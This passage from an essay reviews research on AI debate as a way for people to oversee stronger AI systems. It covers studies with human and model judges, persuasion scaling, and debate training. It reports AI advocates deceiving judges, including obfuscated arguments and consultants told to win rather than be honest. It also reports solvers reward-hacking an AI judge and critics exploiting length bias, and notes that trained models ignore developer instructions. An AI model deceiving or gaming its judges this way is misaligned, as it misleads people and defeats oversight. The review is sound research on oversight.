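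### Arguments too complicated to refute

Most of these theories assume that finding a good argument takes no effort. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) treats it as a computational problem in which an advocate has a collection of facts and must choose which ones to reveal to raise the listener's belief above some level. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

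The listener in this model checks whether the selected facts support the conclusion, but doesn't consider what the advocate left out. So although a debate judge only has to check what the advocates have found, the opponent still has to supply the missing facts or point out the mistake. Finding them may take far more work than making the original argument.

In 2020, after trials in which people debated one another, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a severe form of this problem that they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest advocate breaks its case into many plausible steps. At least one is wrong, but nobody can tell which, perhaps not even the dishonest advocate. The honest advocate can see that the conclusion is false but can't say where the argument fails.

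When the agency gave a false total for its refusals, the tenants' advocate could count both halves of the files and attack the half that was wrong. Suppose instead that an advocate claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. A quick test may show that the claim is false without revealing a divisor. If the advocate splits its claim into "no divisors in the lower half of the range" and "no divisors in the upper half", its opponent has to know where a divisor lies to attack the right half. Finding a divisor can take far longer than showing that one exists, and the dishonest advocate doesn't need to find one to make its claim.

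If the judge rejected every argument that is too long to check, a dishonest critic could defeat a long but correct argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge also can't safely accept an argument just because every step looks sound. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have tried to solve this problem by changing the rules. Collina and colleagues summarise their work from 2024 and 2025 as a study of which problems an honest advocate can win with limited computing power and a limited number of human judgements. In the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, one advocate, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true and does not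 have to find the mistake. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

A prover that can't locate its own mistake can't exploit it under these rules. If the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and the prover has no better information about any particular step, it can't expect to gain by challenging one. Together, the estimates imply that the whole argument is more likely to be wrong than right, so the judge can reject it even if no one finds the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest advocate can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

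Their main assumption is that the case is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument with 1,000 steps is not stable. If each step were 99.99% likely to be right instead of 99.9%, the chance that they are all right would rise from 37% to 90%, and few estimators could reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99%. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument, and a true claim may still lose if only a long, unstable argument can support it.

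## Do people judge more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue?

An honest advocate has to find the flaw in a false case and also convince the judge that it is a flaw. People usually judge questions with known answers more accurately after hearing a debate. But in the two trials most like a public controversy, judges were still wrong 30% to 40% of the time after the debate, or slightly more.

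The early results were mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate between people did help in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the advocates could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after these debates and 74% after hearing only one human advocate, a format called consultancy. With AI advocates, there was no such difference (78% after debate and 80% after consultancy). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used newer models, human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

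Judges have no opinion to defend about a story they have never seen. Rahman and colleagues instead chose a subject on which nearly everyone already had an opinion.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues picked their 68 mainstream and sceptical judges from 650 American volunteers. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. A judge could believe that masks work without knowing whether a claim like that was true, and the mainstream judges were only slightly more accurate than the sceptics at the start.

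GPT-4o played every advocate. Sessions had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions in each. The advocates could cite web pages, including misinformation that the researchers had collected for the false side, but the judges couldn't open the pages. The researchers told the consultant that its main objective was to win, "not absolute honesty". The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

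| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Judge right before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Judge right after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 74 sessions | 79 sessions |
| Changed from right to wrong | 43 sessions | 85 sessions |

Debate, which adds a second advocate, corrected about as many of the judges' mistakes as consultancy did, but it turned half as many right answers into wrong ones. The difference was greatest among judges who had started out right but unsure, of whom 40.7% switched to the wrong answer after consultancy and 11.8% after debate.

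A lone consultant could mislead many judges. Among judges who were right at first, only 49.3% were still right after a consultant argued for the wrong answer. Among those who were wrong at first, 74.7% switched to the right answer after a consultant argued for it. Consultants therefore persuaded a larger share of the judges who disagreed with them when they argued for the right answer, even though nobody argued against them. As in the quiz experiment with Claude, accuracy could still fall because more of the judges' initial answers were right than wrong. Some of the judges who resisted the false case may already have known the answer.

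The abstract's main figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, though they are easily mistaken for improvements over where the judges started. Debate improved both groups by about seven points, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. Consultancy, which uses a lone adviser, lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% but raised sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

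The 4.7-point gap for sceptics was not statistically significant. The text gives p = 0.2, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The text is more believable, because the caption also gives p < 0.01 for the overall fall in consultancy, which was a net change of only six sessions out of 448.

Rahman and colleagues also did not randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy. All 68 did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which could account for part of the ten-point gap in final accuracy. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% doesn't depend on that comparison, but people who paid less attention might have gained less. The study had no comparison group that only thought about the claim for another eleven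 minutes.

Debate also improved the judges' calibration. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, only slightly better than always answering "50%". With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335.

Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change for the version presented at the NeurIPS conference. They report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The gap for COVID-19 was 10 points, so it was presumably smaller for climate.

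### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues used topics people have weaker opinions about, such as mirror molecules and quantum computers. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for some research and lost interest. People who think nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft tend to choose the second answer, which is false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the question, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each person judged only one debate.

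The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. The table covers the four experiments in which people answered the same question before and after the debate. In the last two rows, people gave their second answer before discussing the debate with anyone.

| What people heard | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
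| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

After Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant. In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. In consultancy, where people heard from a lone adviser, accuracy did not improve (16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

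#### How big is the gain?

The 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate improves people's accuracy. Carro and colleagues wanted about half their judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, so when the groups were uneven, they randomly removed people from the larger one. They also wrote the false statements to sound plausible. These choices make sense for testing whether debate corrects mistakes, but they make the judges' starting accuracy a poor guide to the wider public's. The 92 people in the main debate group started out less accurate than chance, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only confused them into guessing.

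The accuracy of judges who started with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Guessing would have lowered it, so the judges were not just guessing. Those who started with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them were still wrong at the end.

The final accuracy of 57.6% means that 53 of 92 people judged correctly, while guessing would have produced about 46 correct answers. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be between about 47% and 67%, so the result could be due to chance. The 57.6% is nine points higher than the final accuracy in consultancy, but that difference could also be due to chance.

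Combining the last three rows of the table gives a steadier estimate. Of the 324 people in those rows, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% were right after it. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Debate seems to have helped, but only by about ten percentage points.

In the fifth experiment, 89 people heard a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. People who answered the question they had heard debated were right 57.6% of the time. Because the two figures are close, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the range of uncertainty around the difference is 28 points wide, too wide to show whether it does.

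#### What produced it?

In both studies, a model argued against a copy of itself, so the gains may not carry over to a contest between an expensive advocate and a free one.

Even two copies of a model may not have been equal advocates. Developers train these models to be truthful, and a model may argue less forcefully for a claim it has learned is false. Carro and colleagues worried that their advocates would start agreeing with each other, so they told each one to keep a consistent position. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the AI systems were much worse at arguing convincingly for wrong answers than for right ones. Some of the truth advantage in these trials may come from this training, in which case it would shrink if the benefits agency used an advocate without this weakness.

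It's also unclear how much of the gain came from rebuttal, which the 2018 argument for debate depends on. A debate gives the judge a case for each answer and lets each advocate attack the other's case. To separate these effects, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a control called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer but neither consultant responds to the other. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included this control. If people did just as well with double consultancy, the city could send out two leaflets instead of holding a debate.

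### Jargon, length and bad logic

Judges can still be swayed by style after hearing a second advocate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, both using facts from the story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by making them wordier, adding professional jargon, using fallacious reasoning, or relying on whatever the judge had heard first.

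Rewriting one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote the arguments of the culprit's accuser in some debates and those of the innocent suspect's accuser in others, so the effect does not depend on who was right. There were too few judges to establish an effect for any one of the four styles.

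The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction. A trick chosen at random would probably have less effect. But an advocate trained to win would select its tricks in much the same way, so 8.6 points may be a fair estimate of how much an advocate could gain by exploiting judges with fairly simple methods. If the false side alone had gained that much in Carro and colleagues' debates, most of the ten-point improvement would have disappeared. The comparison is rough because judging a detective story differs from judging a claim about bioprinting.

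### Do groups of judges do better?

A majority can be more accurate than the individuals in it. After people had judged the same debate separately, Carro and colleagues sorted their answers into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure they found for people.

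People's confidence was somewhat useful for predicting whether they were right. Among those who had heard a debate in the main group or the human discussion groups, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

The result for simple majorities is about what one would expect from arithmetic. If three judges are each right 58% of the time, independently of one another, then at least two of them are right with probability

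0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42,

which is 62%. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority keeps getting more accurate as the group grows, as long as each member is right more than half the time. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. But if each is right only 42% of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong about 95% of the time. For an electorate, a debate that moves people from just under half right to just over half right could therefore matter much more than a ten-point gain suggests.

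Citizens do not make their mistakes independently, however. They hear the same two advocates, and an argument that misleads one of them will probably mislead many others. *SLMJury* (2026), which covers AI models working as judges, includes a formula for how much this matters. If K judges are each wrong a share ε of the time, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the group's average error is

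ε(1 − ε)(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

When ρ is 0, a hundred judges cut the variance to a hundredth of what it is for one. When ρ is 0.1, they cut it only to about a ninth, as nine independent judges would, and no number of judges could cut it below a tenth. If nine independent judges are each right 58% of the time, their majority is right about 69% of the time, far short of 95%. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

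Mixed juries are meant to reduce this correlation. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who show that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest advocate win and argue that a diverse jury may make this harder. For example, an advocate can win the vote of a juror who trusts decimals by adding them to its claims. Adding more jurors who trust decimals doesn't help, but a varied jury forces the advocate to exploit other weaknesses too, and what impresses one juror may irritate another.

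#### Talking it over

Discussing the debate afterward, as jurors do, did not clearly improve accuracy. The 127 people who discussed it with each other met online in groups of two to four, with a coordinator, for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Among those who had started with a false general belief, accuracy stayed at 48% while average confidence rose from 63 to 68. The 105 people who discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers, went from 54.3% to 57.1% accuracy, a rise that could be chance.

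Carro and colleagues ran much larger experiments with panels made up entirely of AI models, and their results suggest that discussion can lead members to abandon correct answers. They instructed some members to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority gave way to the majority more often when they were right. Minority members with a true starting belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with a false one adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

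The researchers suggest that false views may be more persuasive between equals, which would count against the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A less worrying explanation they offer is that the models may have held the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones, even though the instructions were of the same kind. The difference in the three-member panels could also be due to chance. These were also copies of one model talking to each other. The human groups showed no such pattern, with about as many people switching to the right answer during discussion as away from it.

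Requiring the AI panels to agree made them less accurate. In panels where most members started with a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during a discussion that had to end in consensus.

In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and wrong minorities gave way more often than right ones. Discussion improved the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports mixed juries, but not very strongly. Carro and colleagues also varied the members' ages, backgrounds and other traits, so they can't tell which kind of variety helped. They never tested voting in mixed panels.

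### AI models as judges

Debate helped some AI models and hurt others in a study by Carro and colleagues, although the paper's title says that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate. When the models had no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance, and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models probably knew the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and many chances to be misled.

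Some models told to start from a true or false belief did improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, gains about as large as the pooled gain for people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates when it judged without an assigned persona, about the same as the human judges. It was right after 78.5% when the researchers gave it a real participant's background and COVID-19 beliefs and shared them with the advocates.

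How much debate helps seems to depend heavily on what the judge does with a criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate reduced errors by 7.4 percentage points compared with consultancy when the judge was a Qwen model, but by only 1.2 points when it was gpt-oss. The Qwen judge sometimes responded to the critic's opening by checking the work itself. The gpt-oss judge treated the critic as one more voice to defer to, and 92% of its verdicts stayed the same. A citizen who hears that the refusals don't add up could likewise check the total, or could just note that the tenants' advocate sounded confident.

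### Disputes about institutions

None of these trials used a dispute about how an automated institution works. The COVID-19 debates come closest, because the judges had firm views and could not check the sources, but the researchers had found web pages that the advocates on both sides could use. In the benefits dispute, only the agency has the files, so the tenants' advocate may be unable to prove a true claim that it can't look up. Some of the argument would also be about what counts as fair, which has no right answer to score the judges against.

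The trials may underestimate citizens in other ways. Unlike the paid judges, a tenant whose rent depends on the answer might read more carefully, ask a neighbour who works for the council, or wait a month to see whose figures prove correct.

A closer test would not be hard to build. An experimenter could write a small benefits system, make it biased in half of the sessions, and give its records to both advocates or to only one.

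## What happens to accuracy as the advocates become more persuasive?

AI models keep getting better at arguing, so results from debates between today's advocates may not hold for next year's. Greater skill could help an honest advocate find the evidence that exposes a lie, but it could also make a dishonest advocate more convincing. In 2024 debates about short stories, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. In 2026, researchers trained models to win over an AI judge and found that a lone advocate learned to fool it. Adding an opponent largely prevented this, but only when the researchers limited how much the opponent could say.

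### Stories the judge has not read

The 2024 result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. They took questions from a reading test about science-fiction stories. Two debaters could read the story, which was hidden from the judge. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. They wrote their arguments at the same time in each of three rounds, so each could respond only to what the other had said in earlier rounds.

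| Help the judge received | Human judges right | Model judge right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The model judge in the table is GPT-4-Turbo, which also played the debaters. It was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so debate closed more than half of the accuracy gap between judging with neither the story nor a debate and judging with the story. Some of the human judges could question the debaters between rounds, but this made them no more accurate.

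To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had them write up to 32 drafts of each argument. A second model, which like the judge had not read the story, picked the draft it found most convincing. This selection did not use the right answer, so it rewarded convincing arguments equally for the true side and the false side.

The researchers then held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different numbers of drafts and revisions. Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters. The same trend appeared with two other models as judges. With lone consultants, the judge's accuracy fell as they became more persuasive, because choosing among more drafts helped consultants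 with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for correct answers because of how developers train them, so they have more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. That could explain why accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, but alone it would predict the same decline in debates. The judges' mistakes suggest why having an opponent makes a difference. The researchers read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal a key piece of evidence. In debates, the opponent could reveal it, and the most common problem, found in 67% of the mistakes, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations from the story, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter. More skill will therefore help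 honest debaters, who have much to gain from finding better evidence.

This also means the trend may not continue. The debaters were models from 2023, and later ones probably miss fewer decisive passages. Once an honest advocate always finds the best evidence, more skill can only improve how it presents that evidence, and better presentation also helps a dishonest advocate.

The evidence is more limited for human judges than for model judges. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates from two weaker debaters, and accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend. But the questions were different, and accuracy was nearly the same for the two weaker debaters even though the model judges had given them very different ratings.

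### Quotations and word limits

Judges in these debates had some protection against invented quotations, which a public audience would lack. When a debater quoted the story, a program marked the quotation as verified if it matched the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. So, in the economists' terms, debaters could withhold evidence but not forge it.

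Khan and colleagues compared their usual debates, which mixed arguments and quotations, with debates that had only one or the other. The model judge did worst with only arguments, because the false side could lie more easily. It did best with only quotations, and adding the debaters' arguments made it much less accurate. The researchers kept the mixture because people find it more natural to read, and most of the human judges who answered a questionnaire said they relied mainly on the quotations anyway.

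Labeling quotations as verified or unverified only helps if the judge uses the labels. Under the first set of instructions, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones, and it treated the two differently only after the researchers rewrote the instructions. Even verified quotations can mislead by omission.

The other protection was a limit on length. In a side tournament, the researchers asked the same models for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the model judge preferred the longer ones. This made it hard to tell whether a debater had improved or just written more. So they limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, which gave the judge up to 900 words to read in either case. The limit also removed some of the advantage that AI advocates get from making more claims than people can.

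Human judges seemed less sensitive to length. Their accuracy after a debate stayed between 86% and 92% across variations that included arguments of about 100 words and of more than 300. But both debaters wrote at the same length in these tests, so the results do not show what happens when one side can say three times as much as the other.

Longer debates did not help the model judges. The strongest judges' accuracy stayed about the same with more rounds, while the weakest judges became clearly less accurate after two rounds. Judges who heard a single consultant did improve with more rounds, perhaps because the extra questions made them less inclined to agree with the consultant.

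### How large a skill gap can the truth overcome?

Khan and colleagues rated their debaters with the Elo system, which chess players use to turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If the advocate with the true answer stands D points above its opponent, the judge picks the truth with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 400 gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

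When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated, the model judge was right 75.6% of the time. The copies were equally skilled, and the judge did no better than chance without help, so its accuracy above chance comes entirely from the advantage of arguing for the true answer. The judge's odds of being right were 3.1 to one, so that advantage was about 196 rating points in this setting (400 × log₁₀ 3.1).

Suppose the benefits agency's advocate is 300 points stronger than the tenants' advocate, but the tenants are right. D is then 196 − 300, or −104, and the tenants win about 35% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. The last column starts from the 88% that human judges achieved, which corresponds to about 346 points.

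| Lead in skill of the false side's advocate | Truth wins, starting from 75.6% | Truth wins, starting from 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 88% |
| 100 points | 63% | 80% |
| 200 points | 49% | 70% |
| 300 points | 35% | 57% |
| 400 points | 24% | 42% |

The figures below the top row are illustrative and based on the assumption that the truth advantage and the skill gap simply add. Khan and colleagues found that weaker debaters gained less from having the true answer, so a weak honest advocate facing a strong liar might win less than 35% of the time. The last column is even less certain, because the ratings come from model judges and people may respond to skill differently. About 70 of its 346 points also reflect people's guesses, which were right 60% of the time before anyone argued.

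A gap of 300 points is realistic. In the tournament's most lopsided match, a version of Claude 2.1 won 86.5% of the time against a basic version of GPT-3.5, with each model arguing both sides of every question. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 320 points between two products that were on sale at the same time.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which the judge had all the information the debaters had, and these mostly failed to improve accuracy. They had GPT-4 argue both sides of questions from ten standard tests in front of a GPT-4 judge. On nine of the tests, the judge did worse than a model that answered the questions directly. Claude 2 did not improve either when it judged debates between copies of GPT-4, a stronger model. Much of the benefit in the story debates may therefore have come from the debaters showing the judge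 passages it could not otherwise see.

Elasky and colleagues returned to this harder case in May 2026 with newer models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. Unlike an AI advocate, the critic had no assigned side. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models the researchers tested. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. For one pair, the researchers tried a second consultant in place of the critic, but another argument for the solution did not work as well as an independent check.

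In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

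The experiment covered only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it cannot show which one matters more. Both could also be signs of a more capable set of models. The June revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which added mathematics problems, says more simply that debate helps once the weak judge is above some threshold of ability.

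A persuasive advocate may be good at writing or good at spotting errors, and these results separate the two skills. A critic helps by knowing more than the judge about whether the answer is right. If the tenants' advocate writes beautifully but spots no errors that the citizens would have missed, it doesn't make them more accurate. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so later exchanges also added little.

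### Training advocates to win

Picking the best of 32 drafts puts only mild pressure on a debater. Training, which Irving and colleagues originally proposed, goes further because it changes the model itself over many attempts. An early effort to train debaters in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found an improvement in judges' accuracy, using questions from the same reading test as Khan and colleagues.

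Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a more capable model on harder material. (In RLAIF, an AI judge's approval serves as the training reward. Reward hacking is their name for what we call judge exploitation.) One Google model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised each solution. A smaller model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct, voting eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge never learned from its mistakes, and neither player's reward depended on the true answer.

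For comparison, Alice also trained without Bob and only had to convince the judge. Her solutions improved at first, but then her accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, because she had learned to win its votes with wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found the same result for consultants, but without training them. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached its peak and stayed there.

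Alice's peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). When the researchers rewarded her for true answers instead of the judge's approval, she reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the two kinds of reward. Kenton and colleagues did only a few training runs of each kind, and they acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the two-point gain is. They consider the lasting accuracy more important. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when a model has passed its peak and training should stop.

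#### The critic also learns to exploit the judge

In early trials with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think judge exploitation is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players. They penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, which was enough to keep the contest balanced. However, even 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle mistake clearly.

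Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Bob's usual instructions were to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned him nothing, and he behaved like a version of Bob instructed to attack. Similarly, when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training on the judge's verdicts taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. After training, an advocate's behaviour depends much more on what wins the judge's verdict than on what its developer asks for.

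Debaters that were not trained to win may look better behaved than trained ones would. Rahman and colleagues noticed that the advocates in their COVID-19 debates relied mostly on evidence, but nobody had rewarded those advocates for winning.

In a further test of whether truth persuades, the researchers trained Bob alone, using the correct answers. He learned to say whether Alice was right reasonably well, but when his task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was, he improved only slowly. Bob could therefore recognise the truth much more easily than he could get the judge to accept it. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too erratic for Bob to learn from or too hard to sway.

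When Alice argued alone before an even weaker judge, she learned to exploit it sooner. With this judge, letting her reply to Bob's criticism raised her accuracy close to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no difference, but they measured single verdicts by fixed models. Replies may matter more in training, where a critic who expects no answer can learn to make careless accusations.

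Other groups have had less success with the critic. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Their problems were easier, and their model could solve most of them before training. Gould and colleagues (2026), whom Kenton and colleagues also cite, selected the best drafts instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic more persuasive added little. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. In the newer work, most of the benefit comes from having an opponent at all, and a better opponent sometimes has drawbacks as well as benefits.

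### Talking a model judge out of the truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measured how often a model judge chooses a wrong answer that is argued confidently. The questions invited common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, and a second copy defended a wrong answer with emotion and complete certainty. A third copy read both arguments and chose an answer. Neither side could reply to the other.

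Their basic measure, the persuasion override rate, is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. A second version also counts how sure the judge was:

(total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts).

Suppose a judge decides ten disputes and gets three wrong, for an override rate of 30%. If its confidence was 0.9 in each wrong verdict and 0.5 in each right one, its confidence-weighted override rate is 2.7 / (2.7 + 3.5), or 44%. The weighted rate is higher because this judge is more confident when it is wrong, which would matter to anyone who acts only on confident verdicts.

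Agarwal and Khanna tested five small open models, and all of them sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Most did best when each side had about 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may have left out the detail that distinguishes the truth, and longer ones gave the false side more room for rhetoric. Beyond that range, some models became easier to mislead and others stayed steady.

The researchers deliberately put the truth at a disadvantage by telling only the side arguing against it to be persuasive. The experiment therefore measures what happens when an honest advocate does not try to win, and provides little evidence about equally determined opponents. Public disputes often have a similar imbalance, with a public body issuing a careful statement while its opponents run an angry campaign. In the benefits dispute, the dry statement could come from either side.

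Models can also talk each other out of correct verdicts without anyone trying to deceive them. In one *SLMJury* experiment, three copies of a small model graded answers and then debated their grades. In 35% to 40% of the cases where they disagreed at first, the others' faulty reasoning persuaded a copy that had been right to change its grade. After the debate, the group was slightly less accurate than one copy working alone.

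### Citizens are a different kind of judge

Of all this work, the story debates are the most relevant to citizens, because people judged them and the advocates knew things the judges did not. But everything the judges needed was in one short text that both debaters could search and neither could change. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also leave open whether the method works when there is much more evidence, as in a dispute that draws on the scientific literature. The city could build something similar by giving a copy of the benefits files to a body that both sides trust and having a program check every figure an advocate cites. But the agency would still decide what its staff write in the files.

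The human judges were also unusually good. Khan and colleagues paid them $35 an hour and let them practise for a week on questions with known answers. They then kept the 21 of 30 judges who agreed most with the others and explained their reasoning well, and trained those judges to state their confidence accurately. The judges had no reason to care how a story from the 1950s ended, whereas a citizen whose cousin lost her benefit has an opinion and has not had this training.

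Mathematics is further from public life, because a wrong solution contains a mistake that somebody can point to and the answer does not depend on anyone's values. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Their experiment offers some evidence about a dispute over how many claims the agency refused, but very little about one over what is fair.

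Model judges are useful because they are cheap enough to give the huge number of verdicts that training requires, but they judge differently from people. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the models were overconfident, and their verdicts often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. People were slightly underconfident and hardly affected by the order. Carro and colleagues found that the same debates could help people and hurt some models. A model judge's failure is therefore weak evidence that people would fail in the same way.

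Relying on this difference for protection would be unwise. In the detective-story debates, rewritten arguments that had worked on AI judges also swayed people. An agency might therefore not need thousands of citizens to practise on, because it could train its advocate against a model that imitates them. Some of what the advocate learned would probably work on real citizens.

Unlike Kenton and colleagues' judge, citizens can defend themselves by learning from experience, as the people who took the quiz with Claude did. But the experiments that kept advocates in check relied on a referee who set the same rules for both sides and penalised anyone who broke them. Newspapers and broadcasters can do this for a debate they host. When the advocates reach people through their phones, nobody can hold either side to rules such as a 150-word limit.

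## Do competing AI advocates bring people together or drive them apart?

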